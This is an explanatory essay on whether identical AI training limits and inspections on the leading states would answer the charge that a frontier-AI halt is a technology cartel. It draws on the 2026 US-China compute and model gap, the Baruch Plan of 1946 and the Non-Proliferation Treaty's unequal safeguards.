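# Would identical limits and inspections on the leading AI states answer the charge of a technology cartel?

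## What the cartel charge says and what equal treatment could mean

The cartel charge is the objection that a halt or control regime led by the most advanced states protects their lead by keeping others out. Governments raised versions of it against nuclear controls from 1946 onward. In 2026 it became a common objection to proposals to halt or slow frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. American companies lead the field and Chinese companies follow, so a worldwide halt proposed from San Francisco or Washington raises the question of whom it would hold back. One reply is to hold the United States and its allies to the same limits as everyone else and open their laboratories to the same inspectors. How much that reply achieves depends on which part of the charge it is meant to answer.

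An AI halt would mainly restrict large training runs, advanced chips and some research. In training, a developer passes huge amounts of text and other data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, until it performs well. The usual measure of a run's size is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that it takes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 FLOP in 2023. A treaty could forbid training runs above a set number of FLOP.

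Controls on chips back up such a limit, since a large run needs thousands of specialised processors. According to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. This makes chips far easier to count than software.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would restrict research on algorithmic progress as well as training, because better algorithms get the same capability out of fewer operations and so loosen a fixed cap on operations every year. Many existing models have public weights, and no treaty could stop people from running them, so the draft instead forbids post-training (further training of a finished model) above 10^23 FLOP, roughly one two-hundredth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Inspectors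 could look at the training data of monitored runs, under logging rules meant to protect trade secrets and classified material. Much of this comes from arms control. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), took principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The suspicion of self-interest is understandable, because a halt keeps everyone roughly where they are when it begins, which favors the leader. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes a Chinese telecom analyst as saying of American AI companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

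Some American safety advocates have made statements that critics can cite. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that people in the safety movement "actually want to win the race with China", and defends strict controls on chip exports. He adds that tags reporting a chip's location would be key to monitoring an international pause, and would incidentally make it much easier to stop the smuggling of American chips to Chinese companies. The same device would therefore help monitor a treaty and widen America's lead, and an official in Beijing has no good way of telling which purpose its backers care about more. This is evidence of mixed motives, not bad faith. Alexander's essay mostly defends modest domestic rules, and it quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which wants a pause under a treaty that China also signs.

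### Three complaints in one

The charge usually arrives as a single accusation, but it contains three complaints with different remedies.

One complaint is that the leaders exempt themselves from the rules. Identical limits answer this. If a treaty forbids training runs above a certain size in Tennessee as well as in Inner Mongolia, the leaders are not exempt. But members of an ordinary commercial cartel also restrict themselves, by jointly capping their output to keep prices up. Self-restraint by the leaders therefore answers the complaint about exemption without settling whether the arrangement as a whole is a cartel.

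Another complaint is that no one inspects the leaders. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the standard example, since most of its members accept safeguards (inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency) on all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear-weapon states open only civilian sites of their own choosing. Identical inspections under an AI treaty would answer this complaint, because the same inspectors, with the same powers, would enter American and Chinese data centres. The leading state arguably risks more by admitting them, since it has more secrets worth stealing, and its consent would be some evidence of how seriously it takes the rules.

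The remaining complaint is that the rules preserve an existing gap, and neither remedy is enough to answer it. If the United States and China both stopped training new frontier models, and inspectors confirmed it, the United States would still have better models and far more chips. Neither country would be cheating or exempt, but the treaty would preserve the US lead for as long as it lasted. Whether equal treatment can deal with this depends on what "the same limit" means.

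### Freeze, common ceiling and common zero

If state A has 100 units of something that matters, such as warheads or advanced chips, and state B has 20, at least three rules could be called equal treatment. Under a freeze, both states keep what they have, and neither may make more or go further. A common ceiling sets the same maximum for every state, so those above it must come down and those below it may rise. A common zero bans possession for everyone.

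| Rule | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule yet | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Freeze | 100 | 20 | 80 for as long as the rule lasts |
| Common ceiling at 100 | 100 | 20, may rise to 100 | 80 at first, 0 if B builds up fully |
| Common ceiling at 50 | 50 | 20, may rise to 50 | 30 at first, 0 if B builds up fully |
| Common ceiling at 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Common zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The freeze is the form most open to the cartel charge. Its wording is the same for both states, but A gives up only further growth, while B also gives up the chance to catch up. The effect of a common ceiling depends almost entirely on where it is set. A ceiling of 100 takes nothing from A on the first day, whereas a ceiling of 20 takes four-fifths of A's stock and none of B's.

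A ceiling also permits B to rise but doesn't give it the means. If A controls the supply of the parts and refuses to sell them, B may stay at 20 for years under a ceiling of 100, and the rule works much like a freeze. A common zero leaves part of the capability gap in place, because the gap covers everything that leader and follower already have when a rule takes effect, including what their engineers know. A state that once built 100 units can probably rebuild faster than one that built 20, so if the ban collapses, the former leader may pull ahead again.

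One treaty can also combine these forms. A cap on the size of new training runs sets a common ceiling for runs, but it can amount to a freeze for models, because existing models stay in use and no one may train a better one.

### The gap in 2026

The larger the gap, the more a freeze would lock in, and estimates of the gap in models differ a good deal from estimates of the gap in computing power.

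The most quoted figure for the gap between American and Chinese models is 2.7 percent, which comes from Stanford HAI. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 on Arena, a public site where people compare models' answers and vote, and the best Chinese model scored 1,464. The percentage means little because Arena scores, like chess ratings, have no natural zero. By the standard chess formula, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. In February 2025 the gap was only 5 points, or 0.4 percent. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, October 2026) put the gap at around 3 percent and called it the lowest on record, which does not fit Stanford's series. Stanford HAI cautions that a high place on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the site.

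The American lead looks larger when measured in months. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months (range four to 14). CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind. The tests DeepSeek chose suggested about two months. Both parties have an interest in the answer, but CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance and included some that developers could not have trained on, which accounted for the difference between the estimates. On one public mathematics contest, DeepSeek V4 scored 97% against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while on a private software test the scores were 44% and 78%. Seven or eight months looks like the better estimate for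 the period up to spring 2026. Positions shift quickly, however. The Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. If the United States is State A with 100 units, China has about 14. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China's domestic production is not about to close the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory.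 A ceiling that let China rise to the American level would be of little use to China while export controls stayed in place.

Smuggling complicates even a simple count of chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total computing power at the end of 2025, though the range of the estimate is wide. If China made an honest declaration to inspectors, it would therefore list many chips that American export rules were supposed to keep out of the country.

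Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months. If development continues, Chinese developers will reach today's American level in about that time, whereas under a freeze they would never reach it. This narrow gap gives the leader more reason to want a freeze, since it is about to lose its advantage, but it also means that the follower would lose less from one. The complaint that a freeze would preserve the gap is stronger for chips, where the lead is about seven to one.

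All other states together have the remaining 18% or so of computing power, according to Epoch AI. Stanford HAI counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. The list is hand-picked, so the small numbers are only a rough guide, but the concentration is clear. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes many countries as dependent on technologies they neither develop nor fully control, and notes that this also weakens their say over standards and governance.

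They are better off as users. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model, and Epoch AI finds that in 2026 the best of these have trailed the best closed models by about four months on average. Still, a freeze would leave most of the world's governments with almost nothing of their own. Brazil or Kenya could see a bargain that satisfied China as a cartel that now included China.

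### What it would mean to defeat the charge

A proposal could overcome the charge by showing it to be false, by persuading the people who make it, or by getting them to join despite it. Each can happen without the others.

Whether the cartel charge is false depends more on a rule's effects than on the motives behind it. A leading state can propose a rule in good faith that still locks in its lead, or miscalculate and give away a lead it meant to keep. The best evidence is what happens to the capability gap after the rule takes effect. If the leader's capability falls, or the follower has both the right and the means to catch up, the regime is not protecting the lead.

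The evidence of persuasion is what the objectors say afterwards, which is harder to interpret. A government may use the charge as a bargaining position or for an audience at home, in which case no evidence will move it. It may also drop an accurate complaint in return for something it wants. Or it may start to object to the gap instead, once the leaders have given up their exemption. This could be a sign of bad faith, or it could mean that the gap was the real worry all along.

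Governments also join treaties they still call unfair, because staying out would hurt them more or because membership brings money, technology or security. That may be enough for someone who mainly wants AI development to stop. But such a treaty is less durable, because a member that still regards it as a cartel has a standing reason to leave or cheat when the chance comes.

The same three questions apply to each case from 1946 onward. What kind of equality did the leaders offer? What happened to the gap between them and the others? Did the objectors drop their complaint, join anyway or find a new one?

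## The Baruch Plan of 1946: an American offer of inspection for everyone

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Under its proposal, known as the Baruch Plan, an international authority would own or run every dangerous nuclear plant in the world, including the American ones. This went much further than what the Non-Proliferation Treaty later required of the nuclear powers. The Soviet Union nevertheless called the plan an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. Much of the quarrel was about timing, because the United States would give up its bombs only after the international controls were in place.

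### What the United States offered

The scheme came from five consultants to the State Department. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power corporation, chaired the group, and its best-known member was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), they proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would take over uranium supplies, bomb material and the plants that made it. Once the plan was fully in effect, no nation would legally own any of these, or any bombs. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries so that none could gain a large advantage by seizing those on its own soil.

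International ownership was meant to make inspection easier. A reactor or an enrichment plant can serve peaceful or military purposes, and an inspector visiting a nationally owned plant has to work out which. If only the Authority may run such plants, finding one run by anyone else is enough to establish a violation.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier in his seventies, to present the plan to the new 12-member UN Atomic Energy Commission. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept most of the consultants' scheme and added punishment for violators. Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto sanctions. Baruch wanted no veto on punishing states that broke the nuclear rules. He argued that there would be no time for long debate, because a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within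 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

The United States would also have lost its veto over nuclear sanctions, so the rule was formally equal, but it would have hurt the Soviet Union more. Leneice Wu's study for Congress, *The Baruch Plan* (1972), points out that the Soviet Union had little voting support in the United Nations, where most members sided with Washington.

### American bombs last

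The Authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium and thorium and bringing them under its control. It would then take over dangerous activities in stages. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the whole system was working and the punishments were in place.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* acknowledged that the plan would eventually end the American monopoly in both knowledge and physical facilities. The consultants expected the monopoly to fade within five to twenty years anyway, and thought international control would probably speed this up. But the early disclosures would be mostly theoretical, with "almost nothing of know-how". The bombs, the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made their explosive material, and the laboratory at Los Alamos would all stay on American soil for the time being. If the plan broke down during the transition,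 the consultants wrote, "we shall be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons."

The consultants had not wanted to write a schedule of stages. According to Wu, a supervising committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department insisted on it. Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime science, argued in the committee that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. If Washington gave up its monopoly in one step, the Soviets would come out stronger. General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, wanted the stages spelled out to show Americans where they would stand if someone "suddenly doublecrossed them". The consultants feared that a schedule would signal distrust before the talks began, but they agreed to write it because otherwise someone else would have.

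The passage about a favorable position was therefore partly meant to reassure Americans, but Soviet diplomats could read it too. Acheson's covering letter gave them more material for criticism. It explained that the plan required the United States to stop making bombs "at some stage", but not when it proposed the plan or when the Authority opened. According to a United Nations record, after more than three years of debate a delegate complained in the General Assembly that the Soviet side had again quoted this letter out of context.

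American negotiators never said when that stage would come. The most precise commitment Wu found was a pledge to eliminate the bombs once the safeguards gave everyone security. Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm. That same month, the United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini, in the Pacific.

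A transition without an end date could have lasted as long as Washington and its friends found the controls inadequate. During that time the Soviet Union would have been worse off than under a freeze, because the United States could have kept making bombs while the Authority controlled the uranium that a Soviet programme needed.

### Gromyko's reverse order

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a plan that started with disarmament, which Baruch's plan had left until last. Governments would sign a convention against making or using atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. They would pass their own laws to punish violators. A committee would work out how to check compliance, and the veto would stay.

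In a February 1947 speech to the UN Security Council, printed in the *Security Council Official Records* (1947), Gromyko called the American proposals "one-sided" and said they sought a monopoly of atomic production for one country. He called this aim an illusion because no such monopoly could last. He complained that the United States had held up a ban for eight months by making it depend on the rest of its plan, and that some people wanted to keep producing bombs in the meantime to pressure other countries.

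The Soviets also objected to American control of technical knowledge. Baruch had offered delegates enough information to understand his proposals, with more to follow after ratification, so other governments would have had to commit themselves before learning most of what the Americans knew. In October 1946, the Commission's scientists reported that they saw no technical barrier to effective control. Wu recounts that the Soviet member treated this finding as hypothetical because the information behind it was "limited and incomplete".

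Gromyko's plan was weak because nobody could have checked the ban when it took effect. According to *Soviet's Proposal*, a July 1946 newspaper report, the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, listed earlier bans that had failed. He said thirty countries had signed the 1925 protocol against gas and germ warfare, yet all the major states had continued their research and held large stocks when the next war came. Joseph Nogee, a historian of Soviet nuclear diplomacy whom Wu quotes, thought Gromyko had offered a few principles and "no plan at all".

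### Who gives up an advantage first

Both governments said they wanted to abolish atomic bombs and establish some form of international control, but their proposals divided the risks of the transition very differently.

| | American order | Soviet order |
|---|---|---|
| First | The Authority surveys and controls uranium and thorium everywhere | All states ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks |
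| Last | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of its stock | International inspection begins |
| If the process stops halfway | The United States still has bombs, and knows more about Soviet uranium | The United States has no bombs, and nobody has inspected the Soviet programme |

In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) quote Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, who in 1946 criticised the order of steps in the American plan. Wallace said that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the uranium survey would have come without equivalent American disclosure. Baruch's text does apply the survey to every country, so the Americans would also have had to report their ore,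 but the survey would not have affected their bombs.

Disclosing information is also harder to reverse than giving up weapons. A country with the right plants and engineers can rebuild bombs it has dismantled, but it cannot make a rival forget where its mines are. Even if the United States had disarmed first, as Gromyko proposed, it would have kept its experience of building bombs. China would face a similar problem if it declared its smuggled chips under an AI treaty, because the United States could still use the list to tighten its export controls after the treaty collapsed.

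A detailed timetable might have reduced the problem by tying each Soviet disclosure to an American concession. Bush had wanted stages clear enough to make the plan acceptable to other governments, but the American proposals never became more specific than the consultants' report. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any schedule could easily have treated both sides equally, because every stage helps one side more than the other, and the two may disagree about how much.

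Under the Baruch Plan, the United States offered equality at the end of the process but kept its advantage until then. The charge of monopoly was wrong about the plan's end state but largely right about the transition, the only part Moscow could be sure of experiencing.

### The vote and the stalemate

At the end of December 1946 the Commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals. Ten members voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The majority meant little in practice because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. The Council sent the subject back to the Commission in March 1947, and the Soviet Union voted against the Commission's second report that September. In 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving all the reports, and the General Assembly then endorsed the majority plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions.

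Most governments without the bomb were thus willing to accept a plan that let the United States keep it for an unknown number of years. Wu suggests that many trusted Washington, could not afford their own bomb after the war, and hoped to share in the peaceful uses of atomic energy. They had little to lose from a long transition, unlike the Soviet Union, which had a realistic chance of catching up.

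### Was the gap the real reason?

Archival evidence makes it doubtful that the Soviet Union refused because the plan preserved the American lead. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, as the historian David Holloway recounts in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020). Any effective control would have stopped that programme or exposed it. A ban without inspection would have disarmed the United States while leaving Soviet work undetected, so Gromyko's order suited Soviet interests at least as well as Baruch's suited American ones.

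Inspection also threatened Soviet secrecy. Gromyko told the Commission in July 1946 that the proposed inspections were incompatible with national sovereignty, and he later objected that international ownership would let the Authority interfere in a country's internal affairs. These complaints would have applied even if both countries had started with the same number of bombs. In *Cold War to Code War*, ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, attributes the plan's failure to states' reluctance to give up sovereignty.

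The Soviet position on inspection softened in late 1946. In October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that its stance looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. A month later Stalin approved a clause calling for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Holloway cautions that this does not mean Stalin wanted an agreement, since he also had a political reason to present a coherent alternative to the American plan. The details of the Soviet proposals support that caution. The Soviets came to accept periodic visits to declared plants, but according to the Commission's majority their proposals almost ignored the search for hidden ones, so a secret bomb programme could have survived such a system.

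Historians weigh these motives differently. Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. On this view, a fairer schedule would not have saved the plan. They cite work by Holloway, Campbell Craig, Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok to argue that Stalin was unlikely to accept any international control. They also stress that many American officials saw the bomb as a source of diplomatic power and were lukewarm about giving it up.

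Older accounts, which Wu surveys, give the gap more weight. Bernhard Bechhoefer thought that the timing of American disarmament was perhaps the deepest disagreement, and that Baruch's campaign against the veto gave the Soviets a side issue on which to object. George Quester described the Soviet choice as protection from a sudden American attack in exchange for giving up any early move towards nuclear equality. Joseph Lieberman suggested that Moscow might have relaxed its stand on inspectors if Washington had recognised Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere. Wu says this cannot be proved or disproved.

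Wu blames American overconfidence for part of the failure. Official estimates of how long the Soviets would need to build a bomb ranged from five to 25 years, which encouraged Washington to think it could insist on its own terms. Bush and his colleague James Conant had been more realistic. In September 1944, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they expected the American and British lead to last three or four years.

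The newer evidence is stronger because it comes from Stalin's files, while the older writers had to guess at his intentions. He would probably have refused even a plan that eliminated the American bombs first, if it also brought in inspectors who could find his own programme. The gap may still have mattered a great deal to him, since it gave him a reason to want a bomb. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb project, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and that November the General Assembly suspended the Commission's work.

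## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: inspection for most states, voluntary offers from the nuclear powers

By 1964 five countries had tested nuclear weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union were increasingly worried about who would be next. They responded with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968, took effect in 1970 and now has 191 members. The Baruch Plan would eventually have put every country under the same rules, but this treaty has one set for the five countries that already had the bomb and another for everyone else. Governments were already complaining about the difference during the negotiations.

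President Lyndon Johnson tried to answer part of the complaint by offering to let international inspectors into American civilian nuclear plants. His offer makes the treaty a partial test of whether equal inspection can answer such complaints, because the United States agreed to admit inspectors but kept its weapons.

### Two sets of rules

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as any country that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China qualify. All other members promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons.

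Article III sets out how the IAEA checks that promise. It requires each non-nuclear member, but not the five nuclear-weapon states, to sign an agreement with the agency and accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The government keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium and reports them to the IAEA. Inspectors compare those accounts with what is in the plant, and leave seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. A shortfall of eight kilograms of plutonium would be serious, because the IAEA treats that as roughly enough for one bomb.

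The nuclear powers' main obligation is in Article VI, under which all members promise to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline or numerical target, and no inspector checks compliance. Bunn (2003), in *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, explains that the negotiators included the article to win the support of the non-nuclear states. The treaty also promised those states help with civilian nuclear energy.

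This arrangement was less equal than a freeze, which would at least have required the five nuclear powers to stop building weapons. Instead, they could build as many as they liked, while the other members agreed to have no nuclear weapons. The world's stock of warheads grew from nearly 40,000 in 1968 to about 70,000 in 1986. It has since fallen to around 12,000, mostly through cuts that Washington and Moscow negotiated with each other or made on their own.

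### What the objectors feared

Some of the strongest objections came from American allies. West Germany, Japan and Italy were building civilian nuclear industries, and some of their companies hoped to compete with American reactor makers. As Hibbs recounts in *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (2013), some non-nuclear states complained that intrusive inspection would put their industries at a disadvantage, since the nuclear powers would not have to accept it. Companies feared that inspectors would pass design secrets to competitors, and that visits would interrupt production and raise costs.

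West Germany and Italy already admitted inspectors from Euratom, the European Community's atomic energy organisation, and saw little reason to admit a second set, some of whom might come from communist countries. Japan wanted terms no worse than the Europeans got. Italy also sought compensation, and in August 1967 its foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, proposed that the nuclear powers regularly hand over some of their bomb material for civilian use elsewhere.

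The West German complaint was political as well as commercial. In February 1967 Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger spoke of nuclear complicity between the United States and the Soviet Union, which is very close to the cartel charge. He had some grounds for it, because the two superpowers had largely settled between themselves how close West Germany could come to having a bomb. The United States had been planning a nuclear-armed NATO fleet with crews from several member countries, an idea that, according to Bunn, only West Germany still strongly supported. The United States gave up the fleet to get the treaty. In return, the Soviet Union accepted American nuclear weapons on West German soil, provided that Americans alone controlled them.

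India's diplomats had a different objection, that a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons should also stop the existing powers from making more. India had security reasons too, since China had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb two years later. Bunn writes that India refused to join because it wanted to keep the option of making its own weapons, and that Pakistan refused because India did. Inspecting American power stations would not have changed either decision.

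### Johnson's offer

In a December 1967 speech quoted by Hibbs, Johnson announced that once the treaty's safeguards were in use, the IAEA could also inspect American nuclear plants and materials, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". He said the United States was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves." Britain made a similar offer within days.

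This was a sensible reply to the industrial allies. If inspectors also visited American reactors and fuel plants, American companies would face the same interruptions and risk of leaked trade secrets as their German and Japanese competitors. Italy and West Germany signed the treaty in 1969 and Japan in 1970, so the offer may well have helped persuade them.

However, none of the three ratified until 1975 or 1976. Bunn notes that many countries, including American allies in Western Europe, held back until they were satisfied with the terms of inspection. A committee of IAEA members wrote the standard terms in 1970 and 1971. Under these terms, inspectors on routine visits normally go only to agreed "strategic points" where they can measure the flow of material, and a government may reject a particular inspector. Euratom kept its own inspectors and worked alongside the IAEA. Japan later obtained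 comparable treatment for its national system.

The American safeguards agreement took effect only in 1980, so all three countries had ratified on the basis of a promise, before the IAEA inspected any American plant under it. Hibbs points out that the preambles to all five nuclear powers' agreements describe them as a way to encourage universal acceptance of safeguards, which shows what the nuclear powers intended but not whether it worked. The lighter inspection terms probably did more than the offer, because they reduced the burden on the allies' own plants whatever happened in American ones.

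### What the nuclear powers opened

All five nuclear-weapon states eventually signed voluntary-offer agreements, which let the IAEA inspect civilian sites that each state lists itself. The British agreement took effect in 1978, the American in 1980, the French in 1981, the Soviet in 1985 and the Chinese in 1989. According to Hibbs, the American and British agreements in theory allow the access that Johnson promised, the other three are narrower, and none comes close to what non-nuclear states must accept.

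| | Non-nuclear members | United States and United Kingdom | France, Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the treaty require safeguards? | Yes | No | No |
| What is open to inspection? | All nuclear material in peaceful activities | Civilian activities, apart from national-security exclusions | Material or sites that the state chooses to offer |
| Must the IAEA inspect what is open? | Yes, under its standard rules | No, it selects from a list | No, it selects from a list |
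| May the state withdraw material for weapons? | No | Yes | Yes |

The gap in inspection reappeared when the IAEA tightened its rules in the 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the UN Security Council found that Iraq, a non-nuclear member of the treaty, had hidden a weapons programme from ordinary safeguards. In 1997 IAEA members agreed on a model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and lets them visit more places and take environmental samples. Each state decides whether to sign one.

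The United States accepted the full text of the model protocol but added a national-security exclusion, which lets it refuse the IAEA access to activities of direct national security significance and to places and information connected with them. The US government decides when the exclusion applies. A non-nuclear state may protect sensitive equipment during a visit, but it must still let inspectors do enough to rule out hidden nuclear material. The same exclusion in an AI treaty could cover a large part of the industry, since companies and armed forces often use the same models and data centres.

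The IAEA inspects very little under the voluntary offers. According to JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, the IAEA's safeguards statement for 2024 based its conclusions about the five nuclear powers on ten selected facilities, the same number as the year before. Worldwide, the IAEA carried out checks at more than 1,300 facilities. It concluded that all nuclear material in 75 non-nuclear states had remained in peaceful activities. For the five powers, its conclusion covered only material "in selected facilities", and JAEA's summary notes that even this finding allows for material that a government has withdrawn from safeguards under its agreement.

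### Why the IAEA inspects so few of these sites

Hibbs attributes this mainly to cost and to how little the inspections would reveal. In 1993 the IAEA calculated that safeguards on all civilian nuclear activities in the five states would cost more than twice its annual safeguards budget. In 1996 Brookhaven, a US government laboratory, made an estimate that also covered India, Pakistan and Israel. It counted about 875 locations with nuclear material and estimated that inspecting them would take 35,000 person-days a year. The IAEA was then using 8,200 person-days a year for all its inspections, so the total would have risen about fivefold.

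This money would have bought little extra security. Inspectors in Japan check that no civilian plutonium goes into bombs, and a shortfall could mean that Japan is breaking the treaty. A shortfall in the United States would not break the treaty, which allows the United States to make bombs, and the country has its own military supply of plutonium. Hibbs adds that inspections would be worth more if they covered every civilian site in the five states, and that nobody could dispute their value if the five agreed to stop producing bomb material, which would give inspectors a limit to check.

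While Mohamed ElBaradei headed the IAEA, from 1997 to 2009, the agency added safeguards in nuclear-weapon states only if they brought a specific benefit or a member paid for them. The United States paid the agency to verify that American plants were diluting weapons-grade uranium into reactor fuel. Russia supplied two enrichment plants to China and made IAEA safeguards a condition for one of them. Some foreign customers of French and British reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel, wrote safeguards into their contracts.

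Other states were also unwilling to pay for more inspections. Hibbs found that most of the IAEA's advanced members, and developing countries with few nuclear sites, did not want a large increase in the safeguards budget, least of all to inspect the five nuclear powers. In June 2013 a member of the agency's board urged the nuclear powers to open more of their plants. That week the board failed to approve a budget for the following year.

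### Disarmament or equal safeguards

Hibbs concludes that developing countries and most other non-nuclear states care far more about disarmament than about equal safeguards. He doubts that wider inspection of the five nuclear powers would persuade critical states to support other measures against the spread of nuclear weapons. This is one well-placed observer's judgement from 2013, but later statements fit it. In 2024 an Iraqi delegate speaking for the Arab states told a preparatory meeting that nuclear disarmament was a priority, according to a United Nations record. Members at the same meeting called Article VI essential to the treaty's credibility, according to another United Nations document.

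Since the 1980s, some governments have nevertheless asked for wider safeguards at the treaty's review conferences, which members hold about every five years. In 2010 all members endorsed a call for more inspection of peaceful nuclear plants in the five nuclear powers. The call referred to the existing voluntary agreements and the IAEA's limited resources, so it did not oblige any state to act.

Before the 2026 conference, the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties to the NPT, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, made a stronger demand. Its working paper *Safeguards* (2025) called on the five to accept full-scope safeguards, as non-nuclear states do. These would help confirm that the nuclear powers were not passing weapons to others, stop them from moving more civilian material into weapons, and provide baseline data for disarmament. The group therefore wants equal inspection largely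 as a means to disarmament, which supports Hibbs's conclusion.

The same paper shows how unequal duties make states less willing to accept stricter inspection. It says that voluntary measures must not become legal obligations, and that additional safeguards must not harm the rights of states that have already given up nuclear weapons. Bunn noticed similar resistance in 2003, when only 37 of the treaty's 187 members had ratified an Additional Protocol. He thought some might be holding back because Washington had rejected a ban on nuclear tests and was considering new types of weapon. By June 2025, 144 states had a protocol in force, according to the IAEA, so if resentment was the cause, it delayed many governments but did not stop them.

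The 2026 review conference, held in New York in April and May, ended without an agreed document, as the previous two had. The final obstacle was a dispute between the United States and Iran over whether the text should name Iran, but many non-nuclear states were already unhappy with the draft's provisions on disarmament. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. China and the United States were publicly criticising each other's arsenals at the time.

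The negotiators removed or weakened passages including criticism of growing arsenals and a pause in the production of bomb material, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). They also removed or weakened a statement that the treaty's indefinite extension, agreed in 1995, did not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. In the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome*, the group's head, Daryl Kimball, accused the five of "aggressive diplomatic intimidation tactics". His group campaigns for disarmament, so his description is not neutral, but the successive drafts do show the commitments getting weaker. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, still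 found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

The safeguards offers and the disarmament complaint matter to somewhat different groups of states. In the 1960s, America's industrial allies had reactors to protect and relied on the American military for defense, so inspection was a large part of the burden the treaty would place on them. A country with one small research reactor has little reason to care how many inspectors visit an American fuel plant, but it may care a great deal that five countries still have weapons it has promised never to build.

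### Collusion between the superpowers

If most members regard the treaty as unfair, their reasons for joining and staying need explaining. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman combine two common accounts of the treaty, as a grand bargain that most states joined willingly and as a cartel that the superpowers imposed. They argue that neither account works without the other, and support this with a game-theoretic model, which describes mathematically how each government's best choice depends on what the others do.

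The model assumes that most states would rather live in a world where few countries have nuclear weapons than in one where many do, even if that means going without them. A few states want the weapons regardless. If nobody stops them, their neighbours lose their reason for restraint, and the agreement may collapse. The superpowers therefore have to coerce these few, which takes substantial resources. They can manage it only because most states comply without being forced.

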